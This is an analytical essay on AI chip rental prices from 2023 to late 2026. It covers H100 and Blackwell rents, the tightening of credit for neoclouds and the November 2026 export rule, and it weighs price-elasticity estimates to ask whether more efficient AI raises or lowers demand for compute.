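H100 rents fell in 2023 and 2024, but owners of older chips were doing well in 2026. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said in August that the company had signed a contract for Nvidia's A100 chips running into 2029, nine years after their release. He also said older chips rented for at least as much as they had years earlier. He has an interest in saying so, because CoreWeave's accounts assume its equipment lasts six years, which investors doubt. But a customer's commitment to pay until 2029 is better evidence than a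 forecast, and it suggests prices are well above their lowest point.

The price can stay low only if the full cost falls. If the chip in the example cost $15,000 instead of $30,000, the owner would need about $1.07 an hour with the same running costs. A chip price that low would require cheaper production or lower profits for chipmakers.

### Who keeps the profit

An H100 chip does the same calculations in any data centre, so an owner who charges well above cost should lose customers to a cheaper rival. A leading AI model is harder to copy. On this argument, competition removes the profits of hardware owners, while the companies that own the best models keep theirs.

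*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) builds a similar division into a computer model. Robots earn an ordinary competitive return because factories can make more of them, while the owners of AI's intellectual property collect a lasting surplus. Wossnig sets the surplus at about an eighth of the economy's output, and it doubles to a quarter if AI companies gain pricing power and their systems take over whole jobs. Because the model assumes this division, it cannot show that the division will happen. It also applies the competitive return to robots rather than AI chips, which are much harder to mass-produce.

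Heavy demand can bring little profit to the owners of equipment, as it has for mobile networks. Evans describes how data traffic grew by several orders of magnitude over 20 years and the networks' annual revenue reached $1 trillion. The networks invest about $200 billion a year, yet their share prices have stayed flat. The value went to companies that built products on top of the networks.

In chip manufacturing, by contrast, the cost of a leading factory doubles every four years, according to a rule of thumb Evans cites, and the number of companies at the frontier has dropped from dozens to one, Taiwan's TSMC. He points out that even TSMC earned only $53 billion last year, less than half of Apple's profit. An indispensable supplier can still receive a small share of what its customers make. But with only one leading manufacturer, competition is unlikely to keep prices low, and Nvidia adds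 its own large margin before a cloud company buys the chip.

Competition between cloud companies can bring rents down to cost only if the cheaper rival has chips available. In a shortage, every owner of an H100 can charge the same high price, even if the chips are identical. Unlike the first two arguments, this one points to a lasting low price, but only once manufacturers can expand freely and face real competition themselves.

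The owners of models also might not keep the profit. Evans notes that Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies went from nowhere to the leading group of models within six months, and that the leading companies use mostly the same science and training data. If their models remain similar, competition will pass the gains to customers, leaving the AI companies less money to bid for chips.

Evans' figures also weaken the accounting argument that compute will become more expensive. He cites widespread reports that AI companies earn gross margins of 40% to 50% on inference. A rise from 45% to about 84% would increase revenue per dollar of compute by a factor of 3.3, which would close Dwarkesh Patel's gap without any increase in rents. Patel reached the much less plausible figure of 94% because he started from a margin of 80%, his guess for a single leading model. The argument therefore depends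 on whether that model is typical of what the company sells.

### Existing abilities need less hardware each year

AI companies may also need fewer chips to offer the same service. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing performance each year, and that more efficient ways of running models add a yearly gain of about threefold. Together these cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The prices that AI companies charge for a fixed level of performance have fallen even faster, by an average factor of 13 a year in one estimate the report cites.

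The DeepMind researchers conclude that today's AI abilities will probably become a commodity, even if these trends last only another five years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* uses similar reasoning against the worry that paying for inference each time someone uses a model will be a lasting burden for AI companies. The cost per use may be high when an ability first appears, but it falls quickly afterwards.

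Many customers might then stop paying for the newest models. Evans observes that some uses already work well with a small, old model that runs on a phone or on the customer's own computers, so those customers no longer compete for data-centre chips. He attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to a sudden surge in the use of AI for software development, which he calls a fairly small field. If programmers found cheaper models good enough, much of the pressure on prices could disappear. But Evans thinks that if AI companies found a similarly successful product for hundreds of millions of daily users, today's infrastructure could not support it at any price.

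Genewein and colleagues give two reasons why demand for large models might persist. The first is that much of the most useful work may require more advanced AI, which may need far more compute. The second is that in contests such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI encourages attackers and defenders to use more of it, and a model that was good enough last year may fail against an attacker with a newer one.

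Most of the fourfold yearly saving comes from software, which lowers the cost of a task without lowering the rent on a chip. Rents would fall only if customers responded by using fewer chips, and Epoch AI argues that efficiency is more likely to increase spending. The efficiency trend is strong evidence that the abilities AI already has will become cheaper and stay cheaper, but a customer who needs the newest model would still have to pay whatever a GPU-hour costs.

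## What rental prices did from 2023 to 2026

Public records of GPU-hour prices cover only about three years. In that time, the rent on an H100 fell by about three-quarters and then rose part of the way back. Rents on newer chips rose much faster during 2026, then slipped in the autumn.

### The H100's fall, 2023 to 2025

An H100 rented for about $8 an hour during the shortage of 2023 and about $2 by October 2024. Eugene Cheah, whose company Featherless runs language models for customers, explained the fall in an article quoted in *$2 H100s* (Willison, 2024). Companies that had reserved too much compute were reselling it, and fewer new companies were training large models from scratch. Many customers found it enough to fine-tune an openly available model (adapt it with some extra training), which takes far less compute. Cheah advised renting H100s rather than buying them.

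Most renters probably never paid $8 an hour. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis composite of H100 rents that fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, less than the 75% drop from $8 to $2. One-year contracts also reached their low that month, at $1.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis.

That low is almost exactly the full cost in the earlier illustration, $1.71, and about four times the running cost of 43 cents. On those figures, two years of new supply removed the scarcity rent but never pushed contract prices down to running cost. Owners with higher costs did worse, and if Feng and Stiller's estimate of $2.40 is typical, many were losing money on new contracts.

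### The rise to October 2026

SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts had risen to $2.35 an hour by March 2026, 38% above the low. Most observers had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, arrived and did the same work for less. When SemiAnalysis staff looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers they asked had sold out. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years before, and others bid $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has a stake in the market, but its index draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

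Spot prices fell at first. The data firm Ornn, whose figures Andreessen Horowitz analyzed in October, tracks completed short-term rentals. According to the Russian news report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), Ornn's prices for the H100 and B200 dropped to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis' contract prices were rising.

The B200's price then rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to Ornn data reported by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026). That is a 114% increase in about six weeks, but it starts from the bottom of the dip. If $2.31 was 23% below the January price, the B200 began the year at about $3 and had gained about 65% by late April. Tunguz also says that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. In early 2026, however, contract prices rose first, at least for the H100, whose spot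 price only began to climb in May.

By late October, almost every Nvidia chip cost more to rent than it had in January, though two news reports on the same Andreessen Horowitz analysis give different figures. Asianet Newsable reports increases of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives 143%, 111% and 54%, and reports that even the A100, released in 2020, rose 9%. The B200 rented for about $3 in January, so its reported increases would have brought it to roughly $6.30 to $6.60.

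The gap between the H200 and the H100 is odd, because the two chips have the same processor. The H200 has more and faster memory, which helps it run large models, so renters may have been bidding for memory more than for processing speed.

### November 2026

On 16 November the US government closed a route through which Chinese companies had rented chips abroad that they could not buy at home. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reports that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need an American licence to buy advanced AI chips. Data centres anywhere in the world that already lease a significant amount of compute to Chinese firms need a separate licence to continue. The rule took effect on 19 November, and they have 90 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to get the licence.

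Data centres that had counted on Chinese customers began looking for American ones. Mint describes sales talks over thousands of B300s, and the president of one marketplace for used chips linked the increase in listings directly to the rule. The B300's rent fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index from the start-up Liquid Compute cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The rent was still 58% higher than the $4.55 of a year earlier.

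The rule cannot explain the whole decline, because prices began falling before it started. Liquid Compute's chief executive said that the B300's price was already falling in October, and Ornn's data support this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Ornn's B300 price had dropped 24% since mid-October, while the H200 had dropped 16% and the B200 about 9% since early November. B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August.

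SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own AI data centres, cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips in the same weeks, from $15 to $15.50 an hour down to $10 to $12. New Street Research, quoted in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), did not consider this a collapse, since it brought small customers close to what Anthropic and Google already paid under private contracts. The reported Google deal supports that reading, at about $11.20 an hour per chip. Before the cut, SpaceX's small customers had been paying extra because they had nowhere else to go.

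SpaceX was also looking for new customers for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic rents. It asked about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. Anthropic's executives had told analysts that its agreement with SpaceX would not run past the second quarter of 2027, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). Elon Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and wanted another ten gigawatts. Neither company has confirmed that the H200 contract will lapse.

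The largest reported fall was in long contracts. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers, and NOWnews relayed the details. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Cheah, who had explained the 2024 crash, had just agreed leases of three to five years on two Blackwell chips for up to 20% less than the October average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of attendees had come to sell and 23% to buy.

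TechCrunch reported on 3 December that SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all described rents as relatively stable, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. Small customers in some places were still paying more than before. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports an Indian cloud provider's statement that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced increases of 50% to 70%. A customer who had signed at the October 2025 low of $1.70 would pay $2.55 to $2.89, so such increases partly reflect how cheap the old contracts were.

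| Chip | Date | Price per GPU-hour | Index or source | Contract type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2023 | about $8 | Cheah, quoted by Willison | Hourly rent |
| H100 | October 2024 | about $2 | Cheah, quoted by Willison | Hourly rent |
| H100 | October 2025 | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis | One-year contract |
| H100 | March 2026 | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis | One-year contract |
| B200 | Early March 2026 | $2.31 | Ornn | Spot |
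| B200 | Late April 2026 | $4.95 | Ornn | Spot |
| H100 | August 2026 | nearly $3 | Silicon Data | Hourly rent |
| B200 | August 2026 | $5.50 to $5.80 | Silicon Data | Hourly rent |
| B300 | November 2025 | $4.55 | Liquid Compute | Hourly rent |
| B300 | End of October 2026 | $7.72 | Liquid Compute | Hourly rent |
| B300 | 24 November 2026 | $7.19 | Liquid Compute | Hourly rent |
| B200 and B300 | Before the November 2026 cut | $15 to $15.50 | SpaceX | Asking price, small clusters |
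| B200 and B300 | After the November 2026 cut | $10 to $12 | SpaceX | Asking price, small clusters |

### Why the indexes disagree

The same chip can have several prices in the same week. On 16 October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised on-demand price that week was 29% higher, at $3.53, in a sample of 36 listings. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported both figures.

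The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large rentals, which usually come at a discount, while the median counts every listing equally. Suppose a provider advertises H100s at $3.50, rents ten at that price to small customers, and rents another 90 to one large customer at $2.60. The listed price is $3.50, but the average across all 100 chips is $2.69. A university group that wants one chip for a week would pay the listed price.

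An index built on posted prices can miss the start of a shortage or a slump, because providers rarely change those prices. TechCrunch also cautioned in December that most of the data come from neoclouds, although the hyperscalers account for most of the demand for GPUs. A slump that began at Amazon or Microsoft might therefore take some time to appear in any public index.

The November figures differ partly because they start from different dates. Ornn measured its 24% fall in the B300 from a peak in mid-October, while Liquid Compute measured its 7% fall from the end of October, when the price had already come down.

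The gap between spot rents and multi-year rents is harder to dismiss. A three-year rent should be close to the average spot price people expect over that period. Suppose people expect $6 an hour for all three years, but then the spot price slips to $5.50 and they come to expect $3.50 in the second and third years. The spot price has fallen by 8%, but a fair three-year rent has fallen by 31%, from $6 to about $4.17. The executive's figure and the modest falls in the spot indexes could therefore both be right. If they are, traders expect much cheaper compute from late 2027.

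The 30% to 40% figure comes from one anonymous person whose company rents chips, so it gains if sellers believe prices are falling. Cheah is also a renter, but he was describing leases he had agreed to, and his figure is no more than 20%. Some of the fall may also reflect sellers' need for contracts rather than their expectations about prices. A neocloud that cannot borrow without a signed contract has good reason to accept a low rent in return for a long lease, and many neoclouds were in that position by November.

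### Lenders retreat from the neoclouds

Nebius planned to issue high-yield bonds in September 2026 but could not, according to SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay đầu tư hạ tầng*. The next month it borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup for only a year. Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened* reported that its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, admitted some sources of funding, including asset-backed loans, had become temporarily unavailable. He said customer prepayments and other instruments would probably pay for the gigawatt of capacity Nebius was building.

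Some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 15% in October, and its 2031 bonds yielded about 18% by late November, according to *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026). A bond's yield is roughly what the company would have to pay to borrow more. In the earlier illustration, raising the cost of capital from 10% to 18% lifts the full cost of a GPU-hour from $1.71 to about $2.05. A neocloud paying 18% could not profitably buy a new chip to rent out at $2, although a hyperscaler could.

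Feeley argues that lenders now ask only whether the borrower could repay them if the price of compute fell. CoreWeave's next loan fits that argument. Morgan Stanley and Mitsubishi UFJ were arranging the $4.5 billion loan, secured on GPUs and a contract with Meta, so the lenders depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay. Mitsubishi UFJ was among the banks that had become more hesitant about data-centre projects, according to The Information's reporting in SGGP.

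Nvidia grew more careful too. Waters notes that it cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion, and that the commitments now take effect only if the neocloud finds the money to buy the equipment.

The export rule then added legal risk in Southeast Asia. NDTV reports that some lenders delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian buildings serve ByteDance. One bank turned down a $372 million loan for another Malaysian data centre, and at least one fund chose not to join a $300 million loan for chips that Tencent would have used in Thailand.

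A credit squeeze can lower rents at first and raise them later. Neoclouds that need cash have to rent out their chips quickly, and if they fail, their lenders sell the hardware cheaply. But companies that cannot borrow don't order chips, so capacity a year or two later is lower than it would have been. Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among neoclouds. He had something to gain from that prediction, since SpaceX competes with them and had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs, but Volozh's admission supports the part about credit.

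### What caused the rise in 2026

Growing demand is the best explanation for most of the rise in rental prices. Prices rose while the world's AI capacity was growing quickly and every spare chip was in use. A shrinking supply could also have raised prices, but people would then have been using fewer chips. SemiAnalysis points to demand from programming tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, from video and image generation, and from software in which many AI agents work at once. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter.

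Tunguz sees a closer link, saying that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 prices. This is weak evidence because AI companies release models so often that almost any jump will fall soon after one. The B200 was also near its low for the year a month after GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February.

Some of the demand was hoarding. SemiAnalysis found that customers refused to give up on-demand chips, that AI companies renewed contracts for old clusters, keeping them off the market, and that neoclouds ordered early because they expected prices to rise. Hoarding raises prices during a shortage, and the hoarded capacity returns as surplus afterwards. By December, brokers were describing AI start-ups that had rented too much computing power and were quietly trying to rent it to others, The Information reported in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers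 They Don’t Need*. One of these start-ups was earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Cheah had also named resold reservations as a cause of the 2024 crash.

Higher memory prices made the shortage worse but probably did not start it. An owner who installed an H100 in 2023 pays nothing extra when memory prices rise, so those prices can raise that chip's rent only by discouraging people from buying new servers. SemiAnalysis says this happened in early 2026, when server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects. But for cost alone to explain the rise in one-year contracts from $1.70 to $2.35, the chip in the earlier illustration would have to cost about $45,000 instead of $30,000. H100 contract prices had also stopped falling in late 2025, before the sharpest increase in memory prices.

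Credit tightened too late to explain rental prices in the spring. In the third quarter, the neocloud Nscale was still able to increase its debt from $137 million to $5.5 billion, which would have been hard if lenders had stopped lending. Tighter credit may have slowed chip orders from September onwards, but chips ordered then would not have been running by October anyway. AI companies also spent much of the money they raised from investors on GPUs, which added to demand. If raising money becomes harder, they will bid less for chips. According to World Journal, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a funding round even after lowering its target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

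### How the two forecasts fare

The H200's rental price is the best support for the forecast that compute will become much more expensive. It grew by a factor of about 2.5 in ten months, or roughly three per year, close to the 3.3 that Dwarkesh Patel derived from the AI companies' accounts. Rents for older chips also rose, although people who expected cheap compute had thought that better chips would lower the prices of older ones. But the H100's rent rose far less, and at $2.74 it was still only about a third of its 2023 level.

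Patel's argument also depends on AI companies continuing to earn more from each chip, but customers became more careful in the autumn. Rents rose over the year while token prices fell, and spending on AI slowed sharply even though usage soared, according to Axios' analysis in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026). An economist at Ramp, which tracks company spending, said the heaviest users were slowing down fastest.

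The years from 2023 to 2025 fit the other forecast well. During a shortage, companies ordered too many chips, some resold what they didn't need, and the rent fell to about what a chip costs to provide. It stayed there only briefly, and the October 2025 price of $1.70 was out of date within months. November 2026 is a poor test of whether a second glut has begun, because a government rule removed a group of customers who still wanted the chips.

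Three years of prices cannot settle the question, because every index follows the same few events: one shortage, one recovery, one surge in demand and the start of a possible slump. A rise in 2026 and a dip at the end of that year also fit both forecasts, since Patel predicts only a temporary scarcity and people who expect a glut accept that a shortage usually comes first. The two sides disagree about what happens once large amounts of new capacity arrive, and much of the capacity companies ordered during the 2026 shortage will not be running until 2027.

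## Whether more efficient AI needs more chips or fewer

Rents for AI chips rose for much of 2026 even as AI software became more efficient, so efficiency didn't prevent a shortage. It may have made the shortage milder, or it may have helped cause it by making AI cheap enough for many more uses. The answer depends on how much more AI people use when its price falls.

### The Jevons effect

In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Hull and Sattath (2026) explain why in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a paper on cryptocurrency mining. A better engine needed less coal for the same work, but it also made the work cheaper, so factories and transport companies did more of it. The extra work used more coal than the better engines saved. The same would happen with AI if better software led people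 to do so much more work that it used more chip-hours than the software saved.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose a chip does four times as much AI work per hour, and the price of that work falls to a quarter. With a constant elasticity, customers buy 4^elasticity times as much work, and each piece of work takes a quarter of the chip time:

chip-hours after ÷ chip-hours before = 4^(elasticity − 1)

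If efficiency rises fourfold and the elasticity is 0.7, customers buy about 2.6 times as much work, and the chip-hours they need fall to 66% of the old level. At an elasticity of 2, they buy 16 times as much work and need four times the chip-hours. At an elasticity of exactly 1, they need the same number of chip-hours as before. Genewein and colleagues estimate a gain of roughly fourfold in a single year, counting cheaper hardware as well as better software.

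This calculation assumes that suppliers can provide any number of chip-hours at the same rent. If the number of chips is fixed, the rent changes instead, by a factor of 4^((elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity). The rent doubles at an elasticity of 2 and falls to 0.55 times its old level at 0.7. Greater efficiency therefore raises the rent when the number of chips is fixed only if the elasticity is above one.

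The formula also holds only if the whole price of AI work falls in proportion to the computing cost. If compute makes up half the price and the other half is fixed, a fourfold gain in efficiency lowers the price by only 37.5%. Even at an elasticity of 2, customers buy about 2.6 times as much work, and total chip-hours fall to 64% of the old level.

The elasticity may also change as AI gets cheaper. Hull and Sattath give an example where demand follows a straight line and has an elasticity of 3 at the starting price. When efficiency doubles and the price halves, customers buy 2.5 times as much, so chip-hours rise by a quarter. When efficiency doubles again, customers buy only 3.25 times the original amount, and chip-hours fall to 19% below where they started. An elasticity measured today is therefore a poor guide to demand after several years of falling prices.

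### Epoch AI's argument that efficiency raises spending

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Epoch AI argued that such advances were more likely to increase spending on compute, whereas many commentators in early 2025 expected DeepSeek's result to reduce demand for advanced GPUs. Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during years when the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds annually.

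Epoch AI gives two reasons why efficiency might raise spending. First, a better training method improves the model a company can get from its largest training run, which makes such a run more worthwhile. Most of DeepSeek's changes should work at very large scale, so leading companies could use them to build better models instead of cheaper ones. Second, cheaper AI can replace other things customers pay for, above all human labour.

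How much money cheaper AI draws away from other things depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and the rest of the economy. As the price of AI falls, customers spend a larger share of their money on it if this elasticity is above one, and a smaller share if it is below one. For a customer with a fixed budget, the threshold is the same as in the Jevons calculation.

The economist William Nordhaus found that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. As it fell, spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP by 2000, Epoch AI reports, but this share then declined, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one. The article's author expects AI to avoid such saturation if it learns to do most human jobs. Computing hardware accounts for about 0.6% of American GDP and labour for about 60%, so spending on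 compute could rise 100-fold if businesses moved their wage bills to AI.

That estimate depends on AI being able to replace workers in general and on AI work keeping the value that human work has today. Dwarkesh Patel's comparison with an engineer's salary also depends on the second condition. The estimate is also of spending, which could rise because buyers get more chips at the same price or because chips become more expensive.

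Efficiency and spending rose together in the past, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that efficiency raises spending, because AI also gained new abilities in those years and investors became much keener to pay for them. Spending might have risen even faster if efficiency had not improved. The trend does refute the claim that efficiency always lowers spending, but it can't be used to estimate the elasticity. Epoch AI also warns against relying on Jevons' coal example, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use.

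### Elasticities that researchers assume

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how much electricity American AI data centres will use up to 2050. It adds AI to an established model of the energy economy and assumes that demand for AI has a price elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7. If that range is right, a fourfold gain in efficiency would reduce the chip-hours customers need to between 33% and 66% of the old level.

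The researchers took this range of elasticities from studies of internet services and Bitcoin rather than measuring it themselves. They reasoned that users will care little about the price of computing because it is a small part of the value of AI services. That may be true of a lawyer who asks a chatbot a few questions a day, but it is less likely to be true of a software company that runs thousands of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks), because computing may be one of its largest costs.

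Kim and colleagues also tried an elasticity of 1.2, and electricity use stayed within 5% of their main result. But those runs kept the energy per calculation constant, so they did not test how customers respond when efficiency makes AI cheaper. The results depended much more on how fast AI use grows with income, which was also an assumption. Raising that number from 2.5 to 3.5 increased electricity use by about 150% by mid-century.

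Claims of a strong Jevons effect can rest on assumptions too. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulated halving the price of AI in a mathematical model and found that use more than doubled. The paper describes this as empirical validation of the effect, but the result depends on how the simulated customers behave.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for compute has no natural limit, because models that reason at length can always use more of it to improve an answer. But customers will stop paying for more compute when the improvement is no longer worth the price.

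### Estimates from usage data

The best available estimate comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models. Several companies often run the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could compare their sales without differences in model quality.

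The first calculation compared all the models on a given day and gave an elasticity of 0.55, but it was biased because better models tend to cost more and attract more users. Comparing companies that run the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. The preferred version also allowed for lasting differences between the companies and for changes in each model's popularity, and gave 1.11. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

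The elasticity for AI as a whole could still be below one. Suppose ten companies run the same model, and one of them cuts its price by 10% and sells 11% more tokens. Most of the extra sales probably come from the other nine, so total use barely changes. If all ten cut their prices together, the extra sales could come only from users of other models or from people who would otherwise have used less AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is well below 1.11, and that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run.

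They do not show whether it appears over several years. Developers may need months to design a product around cheaper tokens, and one company's price cut in a given week will not prompt them to start. Some of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter, which can automatically send a customer's request to a cheaper company. Its customers are mostly young software firms, which may be more sensitive to price than large corporations.

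*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that models priced 10% lower have only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But the study compares models of very different quality. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $2 per million tokens and had roughly 9,000 times the usage of Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small and much weaker model that cost 5 cents. Developers presumably chose Claude because it was better, so the elasticity is close to useless for predicting how they would respond if the same model became cheaper.

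Older studies give mixed results on how much demand for computing power responds to price. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, found that demand for buying or renting whole servers hardly responded to price, while demand for public cloud services was modestly elastic, with an estimated elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013. Hull and Sattath cite two newer cloud studies that estimated elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. None of these studies measured demand for AI chips.

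| Source | What the figure describes | Elasticity | Chip-hours after a fourfold gain (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Usage of different AI models | 0.05 to 0.07 | about 0.27 |
| Kim and colleagues | Assumption for AI computing | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.33 to 0.66 |
| Study cited by Hull and Sattath | Spot and on-demand cloud rental | about 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Study cited by Hull and Sattath | Cloud rental by type of machine | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.60 to 0.92 |
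| Demirer and colleagues | Companies running the same open model | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Amazon's cloud in 2013 | 1.2 | 1.32 |

The last column shows what would happen if each figure applied to AI as a whole. Since 1.11 is probably too high for the whole market, cheaper AI on its own would probably reduce the need for chips over a few months. A Jevons effect over several years is still possible, but nobody has measured one.

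### New abilities move the demand curve

Elasticity describes movement along a demand curve, which shows how much people buy at each price while everything else stays the same. When AI gains a new ability, people want more of it at every price, so the whole curve shifts. Chip use can then rise even if the elasticity is below one.

In the example with an elasticity of 0.7, a fourfold gain in efficiency cuts chip-hours to 0.66 of the old level. If new abilities also triple the amount of work people want at any given price, chip-hours rise to almost twice the old level. An increase of about 52% in the work wanted at any given price would be enough to cancel the saving.

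AI companies often deliver efficiency as a better model at the old price. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as the original GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, while the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly steady because they were moving to better models instead of keeping the savings. The elasticity of 1.11 comes only from open models, whose prices change often, so it leaves out much of the efficiency that reaches customers as better models.

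People also use AI differently now. According to *State of AI*, the average request on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 in under two years, and the average answer from 150 to 400. Programming rose from 11% of tokens to more than half during 2025. Requests to write or repair software often contain more than 20,000 tokens, because developers include large parts of their code. Lower prices alone probably don't explain this change, since older models could do much less with so much code.

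The Chinese cloud market gave a clearer sign of rising demand in March 2026, when Alibaba raised the price of AI computing by as much as 34% (Cheng, *Cloud providers seen pushing up AI service rates*, 2026). Use of its AI models was growing at a record pace, driven by agent programs such as OpenClaw (Caixin Global, *Alibaba Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs*, 2026). Alibaba also blamed rising supply costs, but if those alone had pushed up prices, use would have fallen. The comparison is imperfect because the higher prices applied to chips and storage, while the record growth was in tokens.

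New abilities don't necessarily increase demand as soon as a model comes out. Demirer and colleagues found that after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of the previous version fell. Total use on OpenRouter rarely jumped after a major release. These findings weaken Tunguz's claim that new models explain sudden rises in B200 rental prices, and suggest that demand grows more gradually as developers find new uses.

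Growth in AI use caused by lower prices (movement along the demand curve) is hard to separate over several years from growth caused by better models (a shift in the curve). An agent that makes 500 requests to finish one task may need both a capable model and cheap tokens, so neither change alone would explain its use. For the price of compute, the distinction matters most if AI stops improving, because efficiency would then keep reducing the number of chips needed for existing uses while no new abilities added demand. The forecast of much more expensive compute therefore depends on AI continuing to gain abilities that people will pay for.

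### When scarce compute keeps its rent

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, uses a mathematical model to ask whether the owners of a fixed stock of compute can go on earning a rent as AI becomes more productive. In the simplest version, compute and other inputs count equally:

output = productivity × √(compute × other inputs)

Compute has an exponent of one half here, so in a competitive market its owners receive half of what customers spend and the suppliers of other inputs receive the rest. Suppose customers always want 100 units of output and there are 10 units of compute. At a productivity of 1, producing 100 units takes 1,000 units of other inputs, because the square root of 10 × 1,000 is 100. If each unit of other inputs costs 1, their suppliers earn 1,000, and so do the owners of compute.

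If productivity rises to 10, the same output needs only 10 units of other inputs, and the rent falls to 10. At a productivity of 100, it falls to 0.1. The rent falls even though the amount of compute is unchanged, because customers spend far less on the output and compute still receives half of that spending. All of this income counts as rent because compute has no running costs in the model. Real chips do have running costs, so an owner would switch off a chip that earned so little.

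The fall is this steep because customers never buy more than 100 units. If they buy more as the price falls, the same equations give very different rents:

| Price elasticity of demand | Rent at productivity 1 | Rent at productivity 10 | Rent at productivity 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Song's fixed demand) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 444 | 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | about 4,640 | about 21,500 |

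Higher productivity raises both customers' total spending and the rent on compute if the elasticity of demand is above one, and lowers both if it is below one. Fixed demand is the assumption that most favours a forecast of cheap compute, but even the low estimates of elasticity from usage data are slightly above one.

Song also considers a case in which compute puts a hard cap on output, however much of the other inputs is used. Suppose the cap is 100 units and buyers will pay $12 for each. If the other inputs cost $10 per unit, the owners of compute can collect the remaining $2 per unit as rent, or $200 in total. If better technology lowers that cost to $1, the total rent rises to $1,100. It approaches $1,200 as the cost of the other inputs approaches zero, and it lasts as long as buyers want more than the cap allows.

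In Song's own simulations, which use a compute exponent of 0.35, the rent without a cap falls from 64.28 to almost nothing, while the rent with a cap rises from 445.50 to 606.53. The simulations use invented numbers, so these results can't be used to estimate rents on real chips.

The cap is also stricter than the limits AI companies usually face. Better software lets the same chips produce more tokens, which raises the cap. If the cap rises fourfold and other costs are negligible, the rent doubles at an elasticity of 2 and falls to 55% of its old level at an elasticity of 0.7, as in the earlier example with a fixed number of chips. The rent can also persist if new abilities keep demand above the rising cap.

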